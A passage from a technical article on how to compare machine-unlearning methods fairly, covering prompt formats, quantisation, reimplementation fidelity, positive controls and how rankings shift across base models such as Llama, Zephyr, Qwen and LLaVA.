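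The forget set contained 2.1 million word pieces from the books and about a million from invented discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. This weakens the objection, fair in principle, that the target was the novels, while much of the trivia is available from fan sites. A better objection is that nobody knows how a true retain-only model would score. It might guess many of the two-choice answers, especially where the wrong option is implausible. So Lynch and colleagues' results show that WHP's score hardly fell, without establishing how far it should have fallen.

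The published WHP model seems to suppress Harry Potter in story completions but leave most of the trivia recoverable. This doesn't settle whether the WHP method could do better on trivia, because nobody chose this checkpoint's settings with trivia in mind.

### What has to be equal

A comparison between released weights and a newly trained model is fair only if the researcher scores both with the same prompt template, numerical precision and test version, and also scores the unmodified base model under those conditions.

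Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how much the prompt's format affects accuracy. They tested released weights from Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method by Tamirisa and colleagues that removes hazardous knowledge and tries to prevent fine-tuning from restoring it. The TAR developers published two versions for biology, both made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Qi and colleagues asked the WMDP biology questions with and without Llama-3's chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, and with and without a marker for the start of the text. The table gives the accuracies, followed in brackets by the share of above-chance accuracy removed, calculated with the formula used earlier for RMU and WHP.

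| Prompt | Base model | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1 | 24.0 (102%) | 28.1 (93%) |
| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 (84%) | 25.1 (100%) |
| Start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 (69%) | 24.3 (101%) |
| Template and start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 (59%) | 25.1 (100%) |

In the plain question format, which is standard for WMDP, version 1 seems to have forgotten more than version 2. In the other three formats, version 2 seems to have forgotten more, by as much as 15 points. The base model's accuracy also varies by 23 points across the formats, so a researcher can't reuse its score from an earlier paper. If they took the base model's 71.1 from the plain format and measured version 1 with both additions, they would report a drop of 35.7 points. The drop is only 14.8 points when both models are measured with both additions.

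The measured accuracy also depends on how a researcher reads the model's answer. The standard procedure compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's next word. With the chat template, version 1 often wrote a free-form reply instead of starting with a letter. When GPT-4o or human readers extracted answers from the full replies, version 1's accuracy was above 45%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares letter scoring with another common method, picking the option to whose full text the model assigns the highest probability. After a fine-tuning attack on an unlearned model, the knowledge appeared to return to the base model's level under letter scoring, but text scoring showed no similar recovery.

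Trying several formats is a sensible precaution. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses six for its multiple-choice questions on the forget set. Some differ only by a moved line break or a stronger reminder that the model may choose "I don't know".

Utility scores need the same care. Adding the start marker reduced TAR version 2's score from 24.9 to 0.2 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 21.1 to 0.0 on the programming test HumanEval. But it raised the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, from 2.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The unmodified model's score changed by about one point on BBH and hardly at all on the other two. A researcher could therefore make TAR look far more or less damaging by adding or removing the marker.

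Numerical precision can have a similar effect. Researchers often quantise a large model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller GPU. Dorna and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues in which quantisation alone reversed the result of MUSE's privacy score for a model that had apparently unlearned its target. A plausible reason is that gentle fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, and coarse rounding can undo such small changes. Comparing a quantised download with a new full-precision model therefore tests the effects of rounding as well as unlearning.

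A test may exist in several versions. Gandikota and colleagues changed Lynch and colleagues' trivia questions from two answer choices to four, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. If each model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the four-choice scores of 66.4 for Llama-2 and 58.6 for WHP correspond to 77.6 and 72.4 on two-choice questions. The gap would shrink from 7.8 points to 5.2 without any change in either model.

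Released weights can have more than one version. Tamirisa and colleagues published a second version of TAR after finding that biology material had contaminated the retain set used for the first. A paper that identifies its model only as "the released TAR model" is therefore ambiguous. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, avoids this problem by stating that its 19 downloaded models were current as of May 23, 2026.

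It helps to start by scoring models whose results are already known. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for a new language model, describes how its developers first try to reproduce published scores for existing models on public benchmarks, then investigate differences in either direction before they settle on a procedure. For unlearning, this means reproducing the scores of both the base model and the released weights on the original task. If even the base model's score doesn't match the published one, the test set-up is probably at fault.

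### Why subtracting the starting score is not enough

A common way to handle unequal conditions is to report each model's change from its own base model. This works in one case in the TAR results and doesn't in another. Version 2 is close to random guessing in every prompt format, but its drop ranges from 25 to 49 points, mainly because the base model has more accuracy to lose in some formats than in others. The share removed allows for that and stays between 93% and 101%.

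For version 1 the share ranges from 59% to 102%. The prompt affects the unlearned model differently from the base model, and the correction can remove only the effects they share, not a sensitivity that unlearning created. It also can't account for one base model being easier to unlearn from than another, which was the problem in the pruning experiments. A researcher who wants to use released weights can avoid this second problem by training the rival method on the same base model, as Gandikota and colleagues did for Harry Potter when they trained ELM on Llama-2-7B Chat to match WHP.

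### Tests that involve more training

Tests that include fine-tuning can give different results even on the same weights. Tamirisa and colleagues used several fine-tuning attacks to try to restore TAR's biology knowledge. They reported final accuracies near chance for two of these attacks and around 45% for a third. Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks on the released weights with the same code, but shuffled the training examples differently in each of five runs. The reported accuracies fell within the range they found, but the best run of every attack reached more than 60%, not far below the untouched model.

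RepNoise was just as sensitive. Its original test did not shuffle the fine-tuning data, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the published result without shuffling. When they shuffled the data, the most harmful of five runs was almost as harmful as a Llama-2 model without RepNoise at the two higher of three learning rates. A released model can therefore look durable or fragile by chance in a single run. The worst run matters more than the average for a claim about resistance to attackers, because an attacker can try again.

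### Public pools of checkpoints

Many of these difficulties are smaller when one team publishes many models made under the same conditions. OpenUnlearning (Dorna et al.) released more than 450 checkpoints, including the models from its comparison of eight unlearning methods, so another researcher can apply a new metric to all eight without training anything.

The pool also contains models for testing the metrics. For the version of TOFU that removes 10% of the authors, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on data that included the facts to be forgotten and 30 on data that did not. They varied the form of the training text, for example by writing the same facts as biographies or as questions and answers. A good metric should give higher knowledge scores to the models trained on the facts to be forgotten.

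ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the right answer, only partly separated the models that know the facts from those that don't. If we pick one model at random from each group, the one that knows the facts has the higher ROUGE score 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A small difference in ROUGE between two released models is therefore weak evidence that one has forgotten more. The 30 models without the facts also show how much scores vary among models that never learned them, which a single retain-only model can't show. A similar group would have helped to interpret WHP's trivia scores, but making one would take far more compute, because Llama-2 learned about Harry Potter in pre-training.

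## What makes a rerun or a reimplementation faithful to the original method?

If nobody has published weights for the right base model and subject, a researcher has to run the training again. The score then depends on how well the researcher adapted the method as well as on the method itself. Even the developers' own code needs some changes, because the new task uses different data, a different model or both.

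Five parts of a method can change when researchers rerun or reimplement it: the loss, the forget and retain data, the parameters that training updates, the optimiser and the stopping rule. The loss and the kind of data it needs largely define the method, so a researcher who changes either has made a variant and should label it as one. The other three usually need some adaptation, because the same number can mean something different in another model. Layer 6, for example, is more than a third of the way through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, but less than a fifth of the way through Zephyr-7B, which has 32.

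### The loss

Dorna and colleagues built OpenUnlearning partly because the existing code was scattered. NPO had one formulation in the code for TOFU and another in the code for MUSE. RMU was implemented only for WMDP. UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions after lowering the score of the answer to be forgotten, was not implemented for any of the three. Two papers could therefore report NPO results, one on TOFU and the other on MUSE, after using different losses.

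OpenUnlearning's version of NPO includes a retain term. Dorna and colleagues tried weights of 1, 2 and 5 for that term but never 0, so their scores don't measure how NPO performs without it. When Lee and colleagues ran NPO without a retain term on MUSE, it destroyed the model's utility.

Working from a paper's formulas is riskier than working from code, because formulas contain misprints and omissions. The OpenUnlearning paper has an example of each. One baseline, IdkDPO, should teach the model to prefer "I don't know" to the answer it must forget. In the printed formula both terms have a minus sign, so a literal implementation would make the refusal less likely too. The description of RMU omits the step that scales the random vector u to length one after its elements are drawn from between 0 and 1. In Llama 3.2 1B, where each layer passes on 2,048 activations, the unscaled vector would be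 about 26 times too long, so a size c of 10 would act like about 260. Neither error necessarily affects Dorna and colleagues' results, which come from their code, but both could mislead someone who rewrites the methods from the paper.

New data can also require a choice that didn't arise in the original work. Li and colleagues built RMU for documents, so applying it to question-answer pairs means deciding whether the question counts as forget text. Dorna and colleagues average the loss over the answer only. Including the question would also disturb the activations for ordinary wording that appears in questions about other authors.

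### The forget and retain data

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, present a system that checks a model's answers for leaks and rewrites them. They wanted to compare it with RMU and other methods on WMDP, but they say the original training corpus is not publicly available. They unlearned question-answer pairs instead, with MMLU's auxiliary training questions as the retain set and OpenUnlearning's default settings.

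The port differs a good deal from the original RMU, which never trained on WMDP's questions and used Wikipedia text as its retain set. Because the port trains on those questions, a low WMDP score could mean that the model has forgotten the questions but not the subject. The port's retain set also consists of the same type of question as the utility test, which may have helped RMU keep an MMLU score of 50.4, compared with 54.6 for the unmodified model.

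The scoring changed as well. Kim and colleagues had the model write out an answer and counted it as correct only if it exactly matched the right option. The ported RMU answered 1.9% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because only 7.5% of its answers matched any of the options. About a quarter of those valid answers were correct, the same rate as guessing. RMU normally gives some invalid answers because its output on forgotten subjects is often incoherent. But training on questions in the test's own format may have made the problem worse, and the two causes can't be separated using the published scores. Kim and colleagues show that this variant stops answering hazardous questions in a usable form, but it is still unknown how often RMU would fail to give a usable answer after training on its intended corpus.

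### Parameters, optimiser and stopping rule

Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, moved ten unlearning methods for image classifiers to a small vision transformer. Researchers had mostly reported these methods on convolutional networks, an older design for images. Laguna and colleagues were fairly careful, keeping the original code for one method and the published settings for another, and searching for new learning rates.

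One of the ported methods, CF-k, fine-tunes only the last k layers on the retain set and relies on this training to make the model forget the other data. Laguna and colleagues froze every layer except the final classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model still classified 94.2% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 77.6% for a model retrained without them. A larger k would have let the method change more of the network. A port can therefore use the same loss and data as the paper but choose layers that leave the method with almost no effect.

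They also replaced SGD, the usual optimiser for these methods, with AdamW. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas AdamW divides the step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. This matters for ℓ1-sparse, which fine-tunes on the retain set while a penalty pushes weights towards zero. A small penalty causes small steps under SGD, but AdamW can move a weight a full-sized step towards zero, however small the penalty, if the rest of the loss hardly affects that weight.

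On CIFAR-10, the ported ℓ1-sparse reached a test accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 78.1% for retraining. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, it reached 75.8%, close to retraining's 76.5%. The penalty was probably too strong for CIFAR-10 in this set-up, and the change of optimiser may have contributed. The transformer alone can't explain the poor CIFAR-10 result, since the same one was used on DermaMNIST, but Laguna and colleagues warn that methods tuned for convolutional networks may not transfer smoothly to transformers.

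The stopping rule is easy to omit because it often isn't part of the loss function. SCRUB, another of the ten, trains a student model to match the original model's outputs on retained data and diverge from them on forgotten data. It then "rewinds" to the checkpoint with the smallest accuracy gap on validation data. Laguna and colleagues kept this step. Someone who copied only the loss and saved the last checkpoint would have a different method, so the stopping rule is one of SCRUB's defining parts.

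Not every method can be trained to convergence. Gradient ascent, for example, never converges. Training every method for the same number of passes over the data may stop a slow one too early. Laguna and colleagues ran most of their fine-tuning methods for 10 passes, but ran one called CoUn for 50, as its developers had.

### Should every method get the same data?

Unlearning methods need different kinds of supervision beyond the forget set. Some need a retain set or the original model as a reference, and IdkDPO needs refusals as training targets. AltPO, another method in OpenUnlearning, has the model write plausible alternative answers to replace the real ones. A comparison can give every method the same training examples or give each one the data it was designed for.

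In *Less is More*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both. Their method, Geometric Unlearning (GU), doesn't use the original training text. It records the activations produced by prompts that make the model refuse or express uncertainty, then uses synthetic prompts that place the name to be forgotten in many contexts to train the model to produce similar activations wherever that name appears. Tan and colleagues first ran six older methods on TOFU in the standard way, then trained the same six on GU's synthetic data. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B and the forget set of 20 authors. Lower extraction strength means the forgotten answers are harder to recover. The model's utility before unlearning was 0.598.

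| Method | Extraction strength, standard data | Extraction strength, synthetic data | Utility, standard data | Utility, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.032 | 0.112 | 0.000 | 0.231 |
| Gradient difference | 0.077 | 0.513 | 0.436 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.099 | 0.627 | 0.418 | 0.594 |
| SimNPO | 0.054 | 0.648 | 0.423 | 0.594 |
| UNDIAL | 0.046 | 0.701 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.062 | 0.696 | 0.448 | 0.592 |
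| GU | not run | 0.172 | not run | 0.577 |

With their standard data, all six older methods make the answers harder to extract than GU does, but they reduce the model's utility more. With the synthetic data, only gradient ascent still beats GU on extraction, and it ruins the model. The other five cause almost no forgetting.

Tan and colleagues conclude that GU's advantage comes from its training objective and can't be due to the synthetic data alone. The table supports that, but it shows little about the quality of the older methods, because the shared synthetic data was made for GU. NPO needs the answers it is meant to suppress, and the synthetic text is unlikely to contain them, since Tan and colleagues generated it without the original corpus. The synthetic columns are still the relevant ones for a company that no longer has the text it must remove, because NPO's better score requires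 that text.

*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative equal-data comparison. Its method, D2F, removes only the sensitive facts from an answer and leaves the rest. This requires labor-intensive supervision. Annotators marked 1,739 sensitive passages in 400 TOFU answers, and GPT-4o helped construct safe replacement answers. The ordinary baselines received the same forget set as D2F, plus the retain set if they needed one. Cong and colleagues then added two simple controls that also used the marked passages. One uses DPO, a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse responses, to make the model prefer an answer with the sensitive passages blanked out to the original answer.

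Plain DPO with safe or refusing answers kept 70% of the knowledge it should have retained, the control with blanked-out passages kept 86%, and D2F kept 92%. Up to about three quarters of D2F's lead over plain DPO could come from the annotations rather than the rest of its design. Part of that share may instead be due to training, since plain DPO ran for five passes at a much higher learning rate, while D2F ran for two. The annotations did not improve forgetting. Plain DPO removed 85% of the target knowledge, the control 81%, and D2F 89%.

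The fairest rule for a main comparison is probably to give every method the same sources, converted into the form each method needs. If the sources are a forget set, a retain set and GPT-4o, NPO can use the answers directly, while IdkDPO pairs the questions with refusals. A method that needs anything more, such as hand-marked passages, should be compared with a control that gets the same addition. Training every method on identical examples is useful as a second experiment, to measure how much of a method's lead comes from its data, but it's a poor basis for ranking methods that can't use those examples.

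### Shared codebases

OpenUnlearning prevents some of these problems. A researcher writes a method once as a training class, registers it and puts its settings in a configuration file. The method can then run on TOFU, MUSE or WMDP with shared code for loading data, formatting prompts and scoring. Some of OpenUnlearning's changes to the older benchmarks only reduce computation. For example, TOFU's code pads every text to 512 tokens, whereas OpenUnlearning pads each batch to the length of its longest text. This shouldn't affect the result as long as the code ignores the padding.

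The TOFU and MUSE repositories now direct users to OpenUnlearning, where their code is officially maintained. A mistake in that code would affect many papers, but more people would also have a chance to find it.

Shared code doesn't guarantee similar results. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison on the 10% version of TOFU, SimNPO and NPO had utility scores of 1.00 and 0.99. Tan and colleagues ran both methods in the same framework, on the same task and the same size of Llama model, and each reduced the model's utility by about 30%. Dorna and colleagues' score also includes fluency, but this can't explain the gap, because a harmonic mean couldn't be that high if one of its components had fallen by 30%. The results probably differ because the two teams used different settings, which users of the codebase choose themselves.

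A subtler drawback is that only methods already in the codebase get compared. Tan and colleagues limited their baselines to those in OpenUnlearning to avoid differences in implementation. This is reasonable for a single paper, but if most papers do it, the included methods become the standard baselines whether or not they are the strongest, and excluded methods such as ELM, WHP and RepNoise get no new results that might persuade someone to add them. Outside contributions can correct this, and OpenUnlearning users have already contributed several methods, including UNDIAL.

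Researchers face a similar choice with image generators. One 2025 benchmark for concept erasure rewrote the methods in a common library, while another ran 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, with the settings from the original papers. Rewriting removes accidental differences between codebases but can introduce new mistakes, so each rewritten method needs its own check. Keeping the original settings preserves what the developers chose, but they chose for their own targets, and a setting that erases an art style may be too weak or too strong for nudity. Neither approach is clearly better, and a method that ranks well under both deserves more confidence than one that ranks well under only one.

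### The positive control

A positive control checks a port where the right answer is already known. It takes five steps.

1. Choose a published result on the method's original task, with the original base model, data and scoring. Decide in advance how close the port must come.
2. Score the untouched base model, and train nothing until its score matches the published one.
3. Run the port with the published settings, several times with different random seeds.
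4. Compare both forgetting and utility with the published result.
5. If both are close enough, freeze the code and move to the new task, changing only what that task requires. If not, find the fault or present the port as a variant.

Suppose a paper reports that its method lowers accuracy on a four-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 64% to 31% and leaves MMLU accuracy at 57%. A researcher requires a port to come within 3 points of every reported score. The numbers below are invented.

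| | Hazard test, before | Hazard test, after | MMLU, after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 64.0 | 31.0 | 57.0 | |
| Port A | 63.8 | 32.4 | 56.1 | pass |
| Port B | 63.8 | 45.9 | 57.8 | fail |
| Port C | 63.8 | 26.0 | 44.5 | fail |

Port B removes 46% of the above-chance accuracy, while the published method removes 85%. If the researcher had skipped the control and started with a new task, a weak result there would have looked like a limit of the method. Port C forgets more than the original but loses far more general knowledge, so a control that measured only forgetting would have missed this loss.

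A researcher can diagnose failures like these by varying the strength of unlearning. If a stronger setting brings Port B's scores to about 31 and 57, the loss is probably right and the same setting value has a different effect in the port than in the original, as would happen in RMU with an unscaled vector. If no strength produces both scores at once, the researcher should look for an error in the loss, the data or the choice of layers.

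Partial controls would help in the cases above. Kim and colleagues lacked the corpus for a full control, but they could have scored the released RMU weights with their exact-match test. If the share of invalid answers had been similar to that in their rerun, the likely cause would have been the scoring or RMU itself, rather than the new training data, which would have been the likely cause if the share had been much smaller. For ℓ1-sparse, the natural control is to run the ported code on a convolutional network with SGD, then change the network and the optimiser one at a time.

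Sometimes a codebase differs from the published set-up. Dorna and colleagues introduced new Llama 3 models for TOFU because users had found the original Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 models poor in quality and prone to tokenization problems. They also test on paraphrased questions. These changes are improvements, but scores from the TOFU paper can't serve as a control for the new set-up. The codebase still supports the older model families, so a researcher can run the control on one of those first.

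Passing the control does not prove that a port is faithful. The published result may have come from a lucky seed, and two errors in the port may cancel out on the original task but not on the new one. The control also covers only the base model it ran on, and settings that work there may be wrong for another model even if every line of code is correct.

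## Does a common base model make the comparison fair?

To avoid differences between base models, researchers often run every method on the same one. Some take an existing model and have every method remove something it learned in pre-training, as in WMDP. Others plant the knowledge to be forgotten by fine-tuning a model on it, then give every method a copy of that model, as in TOFU and MUSE.

Starting every method from the same existing model solves the problem from the pruning experiments, because the initial weights and accuracy are identical. But nobody knows how often the target appeared in that model's training data or in what words, and nobody can train a model on only the retained data. The comparison can therefore show which method causes more forgetting, but not how much forgetting is correct.

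Planting facts gives the researcher more control. The researcher knows every sentence that carried the target, can invent facts that appear nowhere else, and can train a retain-only model by leaving those facts out. But planting is less realistic, because the model learns the facts in a short burst at the end of its training, and they connect to little else it has learned. If such facts are unusually easy to remove, a method could do well on TOFU and still fail on a subject learned in pre-training.

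### Is planted knowledge easier to remove?

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested this on multimodal models, which answer questions about images as well as text. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 concepts (real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits), each assigned to the forget set or the retain set. Each concept has five training examples and ten test examples. The test examples use different photographs and reworded questions, so a method gets no credit for making the model fail only on the training pictures. Some questions come with a picture, and others name the concept in text. Chew and colleagues applied nine methods to two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

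For the planted comparison, they fine-tuned the models on 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks. They then ran NPO on real and invented faces, and on real and invented landmarks, with identical settings for eight passes over the data. On both models, accuracy on picture questions about the invented subjects collapsed during the first pass, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. Planted knowledge also fell faster on average across the eight methods that work by training, but the gap was smaller because some methods caused little forgetting of either kind and others badly damaged the model.

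Matching faces with faces and landmarks with landmarks rules out the explanation that some kinds of subject are harder to forget. It can't equalise exposure, since Berlin Cathedral probably appears in far more contexts in a model's training data than any invented abbey does. The curves also track only the forget set, so part of the fast fall could come from damage that extended to the invented subjects the model was supposed to keep.

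*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference in side effects in an earlier test of gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing 50 of 100 planted people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of multimodal ability, by at most about 10%. Removing 20 real celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

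That contrast is probably too large for the origin of the knowledge alone to explain. Kawakami and colleagues picked celebrities the model already knew well, and the two groups differ in size. They also mention low-rank adapters only for the planted experiment, so training may have been able to change more of the model for the celebrities. GEMMU's comparison is better matched, but it measures speed of forgetting rather than general damage.

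How researchers plant knowledge also affects how hard it is to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models on the same invented facts in different wordings, then tried to remove some of the facts. Facts were easier to remove from models that had seen several paraphrases of each one, even though those models knew the facts better. With Llama-2 7B, paraphrasing raised the average probability of the right answer in an unseen wording from 0.47 to 0.68. A fact was harder to remove when it appeared in the same training passage as facts the model should keep.

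TOFU removes whole authors, so it mostly avoids the harder case of removing only some facts about an author. Two teams that train the same model on the same facts can still create tasks of different difficulty. Their results are comparable only if they share the fine-tuned weights, or at least the exact training text.

### A proof that pre-trained knowledge is costlier to remove

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument in their Proposition 1. Let θ₀ be the model's weights after pre-training, s(target) a score for knowledge of the target, and s(heldout) a score for knowledge that should stay. Forgetting succeeds when s(target) falls to a threshold τ or below. The damage to other knowledge is how far s(heldout) ends up below its value at θ₀.

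Planting knowledge by fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. Subtracting Δ restores the earlier model, which never contained that knowledge, so forgetting succeeds with no loss of performance relative to θ₀.

Pre-trained knowledge is already present at θ₀, so there is no earlier model to return to. Write γ = s(target at θ₀) − τ for the amount of forgetting required. Then, under the assumptions below,

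cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0

The constants come from three assumptions about weights near θ₀.

- **K:** moving the weights by a distance d changes the target score by at most Kd. The weights must therefore move at least γ/K.
- **ε₀:** the retained score is almost as high as small changes can make it. Its slope at θ₀ is at most ε₀ in any direction.
- **μ:** every move of length d, in any direction, puts the retained score at least μd²/2 below what that slope would predict.

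A move of length d therefore gains at most ε₀d in retained knowledge and loses at least μd²/2. The shortest move that achieves forgetting has length d = γ/K, and substituting this length gives the formula. The proof also requires ε₀ < μγ/(2K), so that the loss exceeds the gain at this length.

With invented values of γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.02, the weights must move at least 0.5, and the loss on retained data must rise by at least 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Doubling the required forgetting raises that minimum to 0.18, more than four times as much.

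The assumption about K is mild, but the result depends mostly on the assumption about μ, which is that changing the weights in any direction damages other knowledge. If a few weights stored facts about one cathedral and nothing else, changing them would do no such damage and the assumption would be false. Chew and colleagues therefore assume, rather than show, that pre-trained knowledge is entangled with other knowledge, and derive how the damage grows. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and call the result conditional.

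The paper's own results also put the assumption about ε₀ in doubt. On LLaVA, gradient difference lowered the average score on the forget test set from 60.6 to 1.7 but raised the average on the retain test set from 56.8 to 62.6. (Both averages are calculated here from the six published scores for each set.) The method trains on other examples of the retained concepts, so the model learned more about them and can't have been close to its best on them before. These results don't cleanly refute the assumption, because the retained concepts were part of the training and the weights may have moved too far for the assumptions to apply. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures also fell, from 72.3% to 48.5%. Still, the results show that unlearning doesn't always lower retain scores in practice.

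The half of the argument about planted facts has a different weakness. It measures damage relative to θ₀, which lacks all the planted facts, including those the model should keep. In TOFU, returning to θ₀ to forget 20 authors would also erase the other 180, a large loss relative to the model just before unlearning. The argument does show that a developer who kept θ₀ can return to it to undo any general damage from fine-tuning, then fine-tune again on the remaining 180 authors. This produces the retain-only model with a small fraction of the compute needed for pre-training.

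### How much do rankings depend on the base model?

GEMMU's main results on the four sets of real concepts can be used to check this directly. Chew and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method and model, then ranked methods by their average score on the retain test set minus their average on the forget test set. The table shows that difference, calculated from the published scores, with the rank in brackets.

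| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 (1) | 53.6 (2) |
| IDK | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
| KL minimisation | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
| SCRUB | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
| RMU | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |

IDK trains the model to give answers such as "I don't know". KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. LLMU adds training on unrelated answers, and MANU prunes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

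Of the 36 pairs among the nine methods, six change order between the two models, and all six involve KL minimisation or SCRUB. SCRUB's higher rank on Qwen probably reflects a real difference between the models, because the search covered the same learning rates on both and picked the same one. On LLaVA, SCRUB removed most of the answers to picture questions but left 75% accuracy on multiple-choice questions in text, compared with 41% on Qwen.

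The fall of KL minimisation is less convincing. It barely changed Qwen, where the average forget score went from 73.0 to 70.9. The highest learning rate in the search did best on both models, but that rate was 0.00005 on LLaVA and only 0.00002 on Qwen, so a higher rate might have worked on Qwen too. On LLaVA, changing a shared learning rate was enough to reverse the order of KL minimisation and RMU.

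Some of the ranks also depend on small differences. IDK and RMU are less than 0.1 points apart on Qwen, and the methods ranked second to fourth on LLaVA are within 3.3 points of each other. Chew and colleagues report results from one random seed, so another run could easily reorder these methods.

The broader pattern held on both models. Gradient difference was in the top two. Gradient ascent and NPO came last, and they damaged retained concepts about as much as they removed the target. Chew and colleagues describe no retain term in their NPO, which may explain why it did so much worse here than in Dorna and colleagues' comparison on TOFU. RMU made both models fail on pictures of the target, but they kept most of their ability to answer questions that named it.

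### When a method's side effects change with the model

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined how the same method changes different language models internally. For each weight they average the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on those texts are to that weight. Let F be the list of these averages. They then compute

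change = 100% × ‖F(before) − F(after)‖ / ‖F(before)‖

They do this for the forget corpus, for text from the same field that the model should still handle, and for general Wikipedia text. They use the three percentages to put each unlearned model in one of four classes, checked in this order.

- **No-op:** all three changes are below 1.5%.
- **Globally destructive:** the change on general text is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
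- **Partially localized:** the forget corpus changes more than the neighbouring text.
- **Collateral dominant:** the neighbouring text changes at least as much as the forget corpus.

Twelve methods were run on four models with WMDP. The table gives the accuracy of five of those methods on the biology questions, with each method's class in brackets. Adaptive RMU is the RMU variant that adapts c, and RSV also steers activations.

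| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Zephyr-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.8 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
| RMU | 32.9 (localized) | 37.2 (localized) | 27.4 (collateral) | 83.0 (no-op) |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 (collateral) | 26.3 (collateral) | 63.9 (localized) | 74.5 (no-op) |
| RSV | 70.5 (no-op) | 62.6 (no-op) | 27.9 (localized) | 82.9 (no-op) |
| NPO | 52.9 (collateral) | 39.5 (collateral) | 45.7 (collateral) | 83.0 (collateral) |
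| Gradient ascent | 24.7 (destructive) | 27.4 (destructive) | 24.7 (destructive) | 82.8 (collateral) |

Someone who tested only on Llama-3.1-8B would prefer Adaptive RMU to RMU for forgetting biology and dismiss RSV as useless. But on Zephyr, Adaptive RMU hardly works and RSV nearly matches RMU. Testing on the second Llama model too would not have revealed this difference, because each of the 12 methods falls into the same class on both Llamas.

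The classes describe only where a model changed, so Adaptive RMU counts as localized on Zephyr even though it removed almost no biology knowledge. RMU's move from localized to collateral also depends on small gaps. On Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the forget corpus by 7.05% and the neighbouring text by 6.04%, with an uncertainty of 1.19 points on the second figure. On Zephyr, the changes were 22.10% and 22.55%. The larger practical difference is in general knowledge, where RMU lowered the MMLU score by 2 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 9 points on Zephyr.

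Ataee and Triantafillou list a single setting for each method. For example, RMU's c is 6.5 on all four models. If a method had no effect on a model, the setting may just have been too weak. RMU removed 94% of above-chance biology accuracy from Zephyr and 82% from Llama-3.1-8B. Gandikota and colleagues found a much wider gap between Zephyr and Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, and the settings probably caused at least part of it.

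The Qwen results are the hardest to interpret. Ataee and Triantafillou ran Qwen with its weights rounded to four bits. Ten of the 12 methods left biology accuracy between 82.8% and 83.1%, slightly above the unmodified model. Gradient ascent was one of the ten, though it had raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on hazardous biology text by a factor of about 10⁷⁰. On Llama-3.1-8B, a similar rise came with accuracy at chance. Qwen's combination of very high perplexity and unharmed accuracy needs checking before anyone cites it as evidence that larger models resist unlearning.

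In the same experiments, NPO also looked much more precise on planted knowledge than on pre-trained knowledge. On WMDP, which tests pre-trained knowledge, it changed Llama-3.1-8B twice as much on neighbouring text as on the forget corpus (12.2% against 6.1%). On the planted books from MUSE, it changed the model by 13.3% on the forget corpus and 0.03% on neighbouring text. A developer who saw only the MUSE result would think NPO very precise. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that precision is easier on the books because the forgotten and neighbouring texts there rely less on the same weights.

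On TOFU, most methods left the model practically unchanged. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that removing a small fine-tuned set may legitimately require little change. But on the Llama models, NPO probably failed to remove the target answers. The perplexity of those answers changed by at most about 1%, and a model that had never seen them would predict them much less well.

### How many base models does a claim need?

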